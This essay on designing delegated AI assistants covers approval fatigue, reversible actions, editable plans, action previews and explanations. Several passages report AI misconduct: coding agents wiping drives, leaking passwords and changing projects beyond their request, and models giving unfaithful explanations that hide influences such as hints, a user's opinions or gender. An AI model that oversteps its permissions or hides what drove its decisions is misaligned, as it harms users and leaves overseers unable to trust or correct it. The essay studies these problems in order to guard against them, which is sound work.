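We have assumed so far that a person thinks about each question she gets, but she may just tap "yes" on an approval prompt. Suppose 5% of the assistant's bookings are wrong and each wrong booking costs 200 euros. A prompt costs 5 euros of her time, as before.

| Who checks the booking | Wrong bookings that go through | Average loss from them | Cost of the prompt | Total |
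|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 10 euros | 0 | 10 euros |
| An attentive person, who catches 90% of errors | 0.5% | 1 euro | 5 euros | 6 euros |
| A tired person, who catches 20% | 4% | 8 euros | 5 euros | 13 euros |

A tired reviewer is therefore worse than none. This calculation leaves out the value of corrected actions. A reviewer who catches a wrong booking can replace it with a right one, worth 40 euros. Including that value lowers the totals to 4.20 euros for the attentive reviewer and 12.60 euros for the tired one, but doesn't change the order. The calculation also leaves out good bookings that the reviewer refuses by mistake.

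By a simple calculation, if a prompt costs 5 euros, 5% of bookings are wrong and each error loses 200 euros, a prompt is worth sending only if the person catches more than half of the errors, since 5 ÷ (0.05 × 200) = 50%. If only 1% of bookings were wrong, the average loss without a prompt would be 2 euros, so a prompt would cost more than it saved even if the person caught every error. In Yan's simulation, people who were asked to approve every action refused more than half of the overreach, but people with their own standing rules did not.

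Approval fatigue has harmed people, though there is little evidence about its causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most described actual damage or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Of the damage and attack reports with enough detail to tell, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

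The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, often through a "YOLO mode" that switches prompts off. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, it might show that the agent would run a setup script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

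People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how often prompts fail. They also don't measure how attention declines as prompts accumulate. Zhong and colleagues say that users switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. That is believable, but some users may have been in a hurry, and Yan's experiment was too short to show which explanation is right. Failures in the software around the model, such as filters that agents could bypass, contributed to 218 of the reports, so users were not the main cause of the problems.

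### Fewer and better prompts

One remedy is for the assistant to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. Suppose it makes ten decisions a day, each with a 5% chance of error. An error costs 200 euros in two of them and 5 euros in the other eight. If the user checks nothing, she loses an average of 22 euros a day. If she checks only the two high-stakes decisions and stays attentive, she loses 14 euros, including the cost of checking. If she checks all ten and gets tired, she loses about 68 euros. The drop in attention is an assumption, but even a reviewer who caught every error would lose money by checking the eight low-stakes decisions.

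Software can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can delete or overwrite files without asking because the originals are still there. It must ask before doing something irreversible, such as reading a secret key. After each command the agent sees what changed, and the user reviews all the remaining changes at the end.

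Claude Code was tested with and without YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected those changes in the final review, but a program stood in for the user, so we don't know whether a person would have noticed the damage. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's requests for permission from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, not counting the final review.

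A personal assistant can do some of this by booking refundable tickets or holding outgoing messages for an hour.

Reviewing several actions in one batch replaces many interruptions with one, and related actions are easier to judge together. A tenant who sees three replies to her landlord side by side may notice that two contradict each other. But batching delays actions, so it doesn't work for urgent ones like booking a flight that is about to sell out. With an "approve all" button, users can also still easily approve actions without checking them.

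Standing rules avoid repeated questions, although Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that told the assistant to ask. YoloFS lets users make a narrow rule when the question comes up, such as never letting the agent read a particular folder. Agents are not good at asking for such rules. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), six of eight models rarely asked for a rule they could reuse. When the models had to ask one question per session, only 6% to 10% of the questions from most models concerned a rule that would matter later.

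Automated review takes none of the user's attention, but the reviewer needs to look for faults. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to find bugs instead of checking whether the solution was correct, the share of failed solutions that it confidently approved fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this seems to have lowered its confidence in all the solutions by about the same amount, so it was no better at telling bad solutions from good ones. Claude and Gemini seemed to get better at this, but the differences could be due to chance.

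Opinions from several models are not necessarily independent. When the three models estimated their chances before starting a task, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An automated reviewer can reasonably refuse an action or pass it to the user, but its approval is weak grounds for allowing an irreversible one.

### Building an assistant for the cases people hand over

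Sorting decisions into tiers or writing standing rules means choosing what to delegate by category, before anyone has seen the details of a case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that delegating by category changes which assistant is best. In its model, the person and the software each have information that the other lacks, and the person has to delegate either all or none of the cases that look the same to her.

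Their numerical example can be read as a shopping problem. The shopper knows which of four items she needs, the software knows which of four states the market is in, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The table gives the right maximum price for each combination.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Item B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Urgent item | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
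| Item C | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Error is the squared difference between the price chosen and the right price. On her own, the shopper does best by using the average of each row. This is 40 for the urgent item, which is always right, and 12 for the others, which is usually far off. Her average error is 204.

The software that is most accurate when judged by itself uses the average of each column. In market 1 that average is 14, because the urgent item's 40 raises it, although the right price for the other items is 8 or 0. The shopper will never delegate the urgent item, so better software for her would leave it out of the averages and choose 5.33 in market 1.

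| Software designed for | Average error if it decides everything | Average error if the shopper keeps the urgent item |
|---|---|---|
| All four items | 202 | 54.5 |
| Items A, B and C | 268 | 5.3 |

The second program is worse overall, but together with the shopper it does about ten times better. Choosing by overall accuracy would therefore lead to the wrong product. People choosing an assistant should compare candidates on the kinds of decisions they intend to delegate, and providers should find out which kinds their users keep for themselves.

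This mathematical result assumes that the designer knows all the probabilities and that the person knows whether she or the software does better in each category. In practice, a provider might retrain its software on whatever people delegate, watch how their choices change, and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that this often works well but can settle on a design that isn't the best.

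Careless handovers also lead to larger errors when the software is specialised. In the example, the program designed for all four items has an average error of 590 on the urgent item, compared with 1,049 for the specialised one. The specialised program can't ask the shopper whether she meant to delegate this purchase, because it receives only market information and can't tell that the item is urgent.

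## Making the assistant's procedure understandable before it acts

The specialised shopping program is only useful to someone who knows what it will do with the purchases she gives it. The same is true of any assistant that works unwatched. Its user needs to understand how it makes decisions well enough to predict, in a new case, what it will do, what it will refuse and what it will refer to her.

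She could fail this test even if she knew a true reason for every past decision. Suppose the assistant booked the traveller on the 18:40 flight because it was the cheapest. Its rule could be to always buy the cheapest ticket, or to buy the cheapest ticket leaving the same day. These rules would lead to different bookings if the cheapest flight left the next morning. The reason helps her judge this booking, but she must know which rule the assistant follows to decide what she can safely delegate tomorrow.

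### Rules and priorities

A readable statement of the procedure has to cover the limits in the mandate, the assistant's preferences among the flights those limits allow, and which preference takes priority when they conflict.

Suppose the traveller writes "arrive as early as possible, then pay as little as possible". One flight lands at 21:00 and costs 20 euros extra, and another lands at 20:50 and costs 145 euros extra. An assistant that follows her priorities strictly in order will buy the second flight, spending 125 euros more to arrive ten minutes earlier. She probably didn't foresee this, although it follows from her rule.

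She could put a price on her time instead. At 30 euros an hour, ten minutes are worth 5 euros, so the assistant takes the cheaper flight. This is more sensible, but she would need a calculator to predict the result once price, arrival time and connections all differ. A rule such as "among flights landing within an hour of the earliest, buy the cheapest" avoids the silly purchase, and she can apply it in her head.

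### Plans people can edit

A plan shows the user how the assistant would handle a task before it starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that turns a request into a list of steps in ordinary English. The user can rewrite the steps or comment on them, and the software starts only when she accepts the plan. This lets her add what she knows. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop may know that only the manufacturer sells the official one, and can change the step that searches Amazon.

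The system in *Cocoa* (2024) also lets the user keep some steps for herself. It puts the plan inside a researcher's working document, with a switch on each step that assigns it to the person or the software. When the software reaches one of her steps, it waits for her. If she rewrites a step so that the later ones no longer make sense, the software replaces them. In the evaluation, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat interface and compared them on ease of use, steerability and usefulness. These measures don't show whether the researchers could predict what Cocoa would do, because a person can find a tool easy to steer without being able to predict it.

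*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most informative test of plan editing. In the study, 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks. About half could edit the assistant's plan, and about half could check and correct each action as it came up. The two options were independent, so some people had both and some had neither. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The last column gives two averages because two groups could edit the plan.

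| Task | Original plan | After people could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Setting alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing improved one flawed plan slightly and made all three perfect plans worse. In the alarm task it also led to fewer correct results.

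The flaw in the currency plan shows how text can be readable but not intelligible. The plan put both exchanges in one step. The wording was clear, but this software turned each step into exactly one action, so one exchange never happened. Most people missed the problem, even though a tutorial had explained the restriction. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did when they could edit it.

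People also trusted the plans too readily. Among those who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the flawed plans to give a correct result. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate. About a third of the attempts that started from a correct, top-rated plan still failed. In the Japan task, the software usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of results were correct when it acted alone, compared with 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions.

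He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old, and current assistants write better plans. Better plans may not help people notice the remaining flaws, and people could become less watchful if nearly every plan is fine. The researchers suggest showing the predicted action beside each step. In the currency task, a user would then have seen one exchange where she expected two.

Mozannar and colleagues report a much larger benefit from involving a user. On 162 test questions, their prototype completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user. But the simulated user was a language model with access to a human-written plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that a well-informed partner helps than that an editable plan does.

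They also watched 12 people use the prototype. Seven of them edited plans before the work began, usually to add personal preferences. Five complained that plans were wordy or that steps combined several ideas, which was also the problem with the currency plan. One noticed that the software was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway.

Plans also change once work has started. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for operating ordinary computer programs that keeps each version of its plan visible and, when something goes wrong, revises only the steps it has not yet carried out. On its own, the system failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. On a second run with expert guidance, it completed 17 of those 26 and partly completed 6, with about two interventions per task. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without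 help, and ordinary users might give worse guidance. Six people who tried an early version struggled to understand both the plans and the revisions. A one-line summary of each revision would probably help, such as "step 4 now uses the airline's own site, and the other steps are the same".

Showing users a plan is not much use if the software doesn't follow it, so designers have to test separately whether it does. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests this with coding agents on 497 programming problems, for example by removing a step from the plan, changing the order of the steps or repeating the plan during the work.

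A user may also want to question a plan before accepting it. If she asks why she can't get home tonight for under 150 euros, it helps to tell her which of her wishes conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations of this kind worked better than no explanation.

### Effects instead of commands

A preview should describe what an action will do in the world, because a technical command only helps people who know the software. Suppose a manager has asked her assistant to find a better time for a budget review. A bad preview looks like this:

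> Run update_event(id=8841, start="2026-10-15T10:00", notify="all")?
>
> Allow / Deny

A good preview of the same action looks like this:

> Move "Budget review" from Tuesday 13 October at 14:00 to Thursday 15 October at 10:00?
>
> 12 guests will be notified at once, including 3 outside the company. Two of the 12 have another meeting at that time. The usual room is taken.
>
> You can move the meeting back, but you can't recall the notices.
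>
> Move and notify / Choose another time / Leave it where it is

To predict the outcome from the bad preview, she would have to know that the last part of the command sends emails, and she still wouldn't learn about the clashes. The good preview also lets her choose yes or no. Four of the 12 people in Mozannar and colleagues' study asked for something similar.

The good preview shows whether she can undo each effect. Magentic-UI labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a language model decides whether the possibly irreversible ones need approval. A single label for the whole calendar action wouldn't show that she can move the meeting back but can't unsend the notices.

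Fixed code should read the number of guests from the calendar, since a language model summarising its own action might get it wrong. The code should check the number again just before the assistant acts. If someone has added 30 guests since the manager approved the change, her approval no longer covers it.

### What practitioners see and what they infer

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed another sample of 115. People mostly understood their agents through what they could see, and one interviewee reported understanding "only observable things". In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed. People were less clear about how the agent chose its actions, when it asked for permission and what happened to their data.

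Even so, 73.0% of the survey respondents said that they fully understood what their agents did, while 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 people, more than a third of the sample, must have given both answers. Some of them may have meant that they understood the results but not the steps. Either way, asking users whether they understand an assistant is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what it will do.

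Practitioners judged a request largely by whether it fitted the task they had in mind, and 67.3% were less likely to allow one that didn't. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than its user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

Participants also cared about whether they could undo an action. In the survey, 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes, and Salerno and colleagues conclude that prompts should state whether and how an action can be reversed. The evidence that reversibility matters is weaker, because the survey did not compare recoverable deletions with permanent ones.

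The effects of refusing a request were also hard to predict. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusal. A refusal could mean "don't open my password file", which rules out one action, or "don't do anything that needs my password", which rules out a whole approach. A prompt with a single "deny" button doesn't show which meaning the software will assume.

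The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and programmers are unusual in that they can compare two versions of a file line by line and restore the old one. A traveller usually sees only the finished booking, so a travel assistant has to show more of what it did.

### Memory and records

An assistant that works from beliefs about its user should let her see them. Magentic-UI has a gallery of saved plans that people can inspect, edit and run again, but it stores ways of doing tasks and not preferences. For a personal assistant, an entry might read:

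> Prefers flights before 9:00. Inferred from four bookings between March and June. Used to choose between flights at similar prices. Correct / Delete

The traveller can see that all four bookings were for the same early client meeting. Without the source, she might have accepted the entry as a fair description of herself. She also needs the note on its use to know which decisions the entry affects.

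Approvals are a particularly unreliable source of preferences. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of those asked about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and some interviewees approved things because they were in a hurry. The assistant should therefore ask the user to confirm an entry such as "happy to buy seat upgrades, inferred from 14 approvals" before treating it as a preference.

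A record of actions lets her check her predictions against what happened. A useful entry would read, "I booked the 18:40 flight, the cheapest one landing within an hour of the earliest, for 120 euros extra. I didn't ask you first because the total was under 150 euros." The record should also include what the assistant refused to do and what it referred to her, since she needs to predict those too.

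Of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 57.9% wanted a lasting record and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skipped or read less of the reasoning their agent displayed because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. The record should therefore start with purchases, messages and anything unexpected, and keep the details one click away.

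### Fixed rules and learned policies

Fixed rules are predictable, but they can break when circumstances change. Venkatesan and colleagues give the example of office scripts that look for a button in a particular place and fail when someone redesigns the page. The travel mandate has a similar weakness. If an airline cancels a flight at 23:30, there may be no other flight on the same calendar day, so the assistant has to wake the traveller to make a decision she might gladly have delegated.

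A learned policy changes with feedback from its user. Salerno and colleagues mention Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input. The user no longer has to foresee every case, but what she has learned about the assistant may be wrong a few months later. Users of Electric Elves, the early office assistants, were unsettled when their assistants changed behaviour. If a user approves requests carelessly, a policy that learns from those approvals also becomes more permissive when she is paying the least attention.

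A sensible compromise is to keep the limits fixed and let the assistant learn only how to choose within them. The assistant can propose a change to a limit, which takes effect once the user accepts it. If a language model interprets the limits, switching to a new model may change what they allow even when the wording stays the same, because the new model may interpret a phrase like "a reasonable connection" differently.

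When behaviour does change, the user needs a notice like this one:

> From Monday 12 October, flights with a connection under 60 minutes will need your approval. Until now, only connections under 45 minutes did.
>
> Reason: you rejected three such flights in September.
>
> Of your last 40 bookings, 3 would have come to you for approval. Your spending limit is the same.
>
> Keep the new rule / Go back to the old one

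The notice gives the old and new behaviour, the date, the cause, what stays the same and how to return to the old behaviour. The count of past bookings is probably the most useful part, because she couldn't tell from "improved handling of connections" how often she will notice the change. The provider can get the count by running both versions on her old cases. If the cause is a new model and nobody can state the change as a rule, the provider can still run this comparison and list the decisions that would have differed.

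A change that makes the assistant ask the user more often can usually take effect immediately, but one that lets it do more without asking should wait for the user's consent.

### A prediction test

A designer can test all this in an afternoon with about 20 users. Each user reads the statement of rules and tries the assistant on a few tasks. She then gets new cases and writes down whether the assistant will act, ask her or refuse. For the travel mandate, the cases could be these:

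| New case | What the assistant should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flight later the same day costs 120 euros extra | Act | It is within every limit |
| The airline offers a free seat on a flight two hours later | Act | The mandate allows free rebooking |
| The only free seat leaves at seven the next morning | Ask | It means an overnight stay |
| The airline moves the flight by three hours without cancelling it | Ask | The mandate covers only cancellations |
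| The airline will waive a fee if the traveller says she is ill | Refuse to say so | It would be a lie |
| A seller asks for the most she would pay | Refuse to tell | The limit is confidential |

The designer runs the assistant several times on each of the same cases in a test account. If it books on some runs of a case and asks first on others, no user could have predicted what it would do, and the designer has to fix the assistant before blaming the explanation.

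Someone who gives the same answer every time gets two of the six cases right, so an average of three would be a poor result. The results for each case are more useful than the average. Suppose 13 of 20 users expect the assistant to deal with the three-hour delay. They would put their phones away and miss the assistant's question. The designer could extend the mandate to cover delays or state that it doesn't. Cases where users expect a question but the assistant acts need fixing first if the action is hard to undo.

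The designer can compare two previews by showing each one to a random half of the users, though with ten people in each half, only a large difference would be meaningful. The designer needs to give users new cases after each revision, because they may remember the old answers.

A good score shows only that people can predict the assistant. An assistant that asked the user about every case would get a perfect score, so the designer should also count how many cases it handles without asking.

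## Explaining a particular decision

Even a user who can predict her assistant well will sometimes be surprised. Suppose a manager's mandate requires her assistant to decline meetings without an agenda once she has 20 hours of meetings in a week. One Monday she finds that it has declined a meeting about prices, which her colleague Daniel had proposed for Thursday 15 October. She would have liked to go and wants to know why the assistant declined it, and other people may ask too.

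### Who is asking

The manager needs an explanation so she can correct the assistant. If it relied on a wrong fact or on a rule she no longer wants, she has to find out which before the next invitation arrives.

Daniel, a third party, may want to contest the outcome. He can't change her rules, but he could send a better invitation or tell her that the assistant misread the first one.

An auditor has to find causes across many decisions. If junior staff complain that the assistant turns them away more often than it does directors, the auditor needs records to count and compare, because a written explanation for each meeting won't show whether the complaint is justified.

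These people need different explanations, because Daniel should not see the manager's calendar and the manager doesn't want to read a log. But each explanation has to come from the same record of the decision, or the manager and Daniel may get contradictory reasons.

### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Its main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected, and philosophers call that expected alternative the foil. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason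 to do either.

The manager's question, "Why did you decline Daniel's meeting?", could have several foils, each with a different answer:

| What she expected | Answer |
|---|---|
| The assistant would accept the meeting | It had no agenda, and she already had 21 hours of meetings |
| The assistant would suggest another week | Her rule says to decline and doesn't mention new dates |
| Daniel would get the same answer as Ben, whose meeting the assistant accepted | Ben sent an agenda |
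| Daniel would get the same answer as last week | She had only 15 hours of meetings that week |

Contrast makes explanations shorter because they only need to cover the difference between what happened and the foil, the alternative the person had in mind. People often don't state the foil, so software could guess it from what would normally have happened, or ask. If an assistant declines a meeting, the most likely foil is accepting it, so the assistant can first explain why it didn't accept, then offer to explain why it didn't choose other alternatives.

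Miller also found that people want one or two causes rather than the full list, and that causes explain better than probabilities. "You turn down 87% of meetings like this" doesn't help the manager much unless she learns what about those meetings makes her turn them down.

The content of a useful explanation follows from what people need to do with it:

- The options considered show whether the assistant ever looked at the one she wanted.
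- The facts and preferences used, with their sources, let her spot a wrong one.
- The rule or weight that decided the matter tells her what to change if the facts were right.
- The assistant's confidence shows where to look first, provided that it concerns a particular fact and not the decision as a whole.
- A statement of what would have changed the result shows how to get a different one.

The last item is called a counterfactual explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes it as one that points to the changes in the input that would have led to another outcome, and notes how well this fits Miller's account. There are usually many such changes, so somebody has to choose which to mention. It might be true that the assistant would have accepted if the chief executive had sent the invitation, but it is more useful to tell Daniel about a change he can make, such as sending an agenda.

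Most people won't read five items about one meeting, so the explanation should begin with the reason that decided the outcome and the change that would have reversed it.

### A declined meeting, explained three ways

Ordinary code applies the manager's 20-hour rule, but a language model sorts her calendar entries into meetings and everything else. This week it counted a three-hour training session on Wednesday as a meeting, which she never intended. A vague explanation would read:

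> I declined Daniel's meeting to protect your time for your priorities.

Nobody could call this false, but it would fit almost any meeting the assistant declined, so she learns nothing from it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would read:

> I declined Daniel's meeting because your board report is due on Friday and you need Thursday afternoon to finish it.

The report really is due on Friday, and she might even think this a better reason than the real one. But the deadline played no part in the decision. If she replies that the report is already finished, the assistant will still decline the next meeting like this one. A faithful explanation names what produced the decision:

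> I declined Daniel's meeting on Thursday because it had no agenda and you already had 21 hours of meetings this week. Your limit for accepting meetings without an agenda is 20.
>
> I wasn't sure whether Wednesday's three-hour training counts as a meeting. I counted it. Without it you would have had 18 hours, and I would have accepted.
>
> I didn't suggest another week because your rule doesn't mention new dates.
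>
> Accept the meeting now / Stop counting training / Change the rule

She can now correct the actual mistake with one tap. Daniel only needs to know that his invitation had no agenda, that the assistant will reconsider it if he sends one, and how to reach the manager directly.

The explanation about the board report is what Miller calls a justification, which tells someone why a decision is good but not necessarily how it came about. He points out that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading her that a decision was right may matter more than giving her the true cause. The software's goal then differs from hers. A provider that chooses between explanations by asking users which they find more convincing could easily choose the one about the board report.

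People don't seem to be well protected against uninformative explanations. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), a dissertation on how people deal with AI in moral and social matters, cites work by Eiband and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which can make a system seem more trustworthy even though they add no real information about how it decided.

A better test is to change the circumstance cited in the explanation and check whether the decision changes. If the designer moves the board report's deadline to the following month and the assistant still declines Daniel's meeting, the deadline was not the deciding factor.

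### Do models name what influenced them?

When fixed code makes a decision, the software can generate an explanation from the rule that applied. A language model's explanation is usually more text from the same model, with no guarantee that it describes how the decision was made. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. This looks like a record of how the model decided, so researchers have tested whether it is accurate.

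The usual way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. In 2025, Anthropic gave models test questions that included a hint to the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the experiment, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The models could have answered these questions without writing out any steps, and a chain of thought may be more informative when the model needs the steps to reach its answer.

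In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted this share better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user only 53.9% of the time. This matters for an assistant that hears its user's opinions all day. It may choose an option because she seemed to favour it, then give her a reason that sounds unrelated to her opinion.

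Users usually see only the final answer, which seems to reveal less than the chain of thought. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. Only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%.

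Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A word count can't establish this, because a model may mention a hint in order to dismiss it, and a short answer leaves out most things. The acknowledgement rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

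Length is no guide either. Young notes that in Anthropic's experiment the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models taking illogical shortcuts without them and presenting the shortcuts as sound reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own work in a separate session, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where humans had confirmed one. The paper interprets this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, Claude also flagged a step in 40 other answers without a confirmed shortcut.

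### A more favourable test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests stop working as models improve, because better models no longer fall for hints. They propose asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Their test goes like this:

1. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
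2. The researchers pick a similar case from real data, with at most two details changed.
3. A second model guesses how the first will decide the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

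If the second model guesses 80% of cases correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation adds 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

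Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five of the models making predictions got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or act and kill four women. It did nothing. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it acted and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

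Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common where education or occupation had changed, but no more common where sex, race or age had. They therefore did not find that such failures mainly hid prejudice.

These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still convey most of how a model decides. A user who reads many explanations will probably learn something about her assistant, but any single explanation may be wrong about the decision she cares about. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because models, not people, made the predictions, and every case had only two possible answers.

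Users often can't inspect the raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives callers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Google shows the full text in its own console but passes only a cryptographic signature to software that calls the model. Outsiders also can't easily track whether reasoning is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that none of the three leading developers publishes all the measures needed to judge this, and that what they do publish rests largely on their own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that auditors would need methods beyond reading it.

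### What the records can establish

Ordinary code can keep records of what goes into a model and what comes out, without relying on the model's account of itself.

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which messages, calendar entries and preferences the assistant received | Which of them mattered |
| Rules triggered | Which rule applied, in which version and with what numbers | Why a model called the training session a meeting |
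| Tool calls | What the assistant looked up, sent, booked or cancelled, and when | Why it chose that action over others it could have taken |

In the manager's case, the records are enough to explain the refusal. They show a total of 21 hours, an invitation without an agenda and a rule requiring the assistant to decline. They can also show that an explanation is false. If the inputs never included the board report, its deadline can't have been the reason. But finding the report in the inputs wouldn't prove that its deadline was the reason, because an assistant can receive a fact without using it.

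When a model chose among permitted options, the best evidence of why comes from running the decision again with one thing changed. Suppose a model, not a rule, decides which meetings an assistant accepts. The auditor takes 200 old invitations and has the assistant decide each one twice in a test account, once with the sender described as an intern and once as a director. It declines 60 of the interns' invitations and 40 of the directors'. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor also reruns the invitations unchanged. If only three or four decisions change in that rerun, chance is a poor explanation for the gap of 20, and the auditor can conclude that job titles affect the assistant's choices, even if it has never mentioned them in an explanation.

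This method revealed the role of gender in GPT-5.2's dilemma. It needs the original inputs and the same version of the model, so the question becomes much harder to answer if the provider deletes either. The method also finds only the influences that somebody thought to test.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by giving the model less to decide. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a small program that works out the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer was reached, although the model may have mistranslated the question. The manager's rule works in a similar way, and the miscounted training session shows the remaining risk. Young notes that the method doesn't suit open-ended questions, which are hard to turn into a program. Whether Daniel will be offended is probably such a question.

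### What explanations do to people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in early experiments that had seemed to support researchers' hope that explanations would help people tell good advice from bad. In the studies they reviewed, the software was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, the software alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the software more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood the software better.

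Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the software did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing how confident the software was. Explanations led people to accept more of the software's advice whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

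A user who delegates a decision gets no advice to accept or reject, but she can still choose to undo what the assistant did. If explanations have the same effect here, a fluent explanation will make her less likely to cancel a bad booking while she can. This is a guess, because none of the participants in these experiments were reviewing an action that software had already taken.

Newer trials suggest that people's trust in software depends more on whether it agrees with them than on whether it explains its decisions. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had 263 people without medical training decide which patients to treat first in simulated emergencies, then rate their trust in software that had faced the same choices. Some saw the software's explanations, some could open them with a button, and some got none. When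 the software had made the same choice as they had, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. People who got no explanation trusted it less, but that difference could be due to chance. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the software. This is worrying because a person learns most from an explanation when she and the software disagree, and because the study did not measure whether the software deserved the trust.

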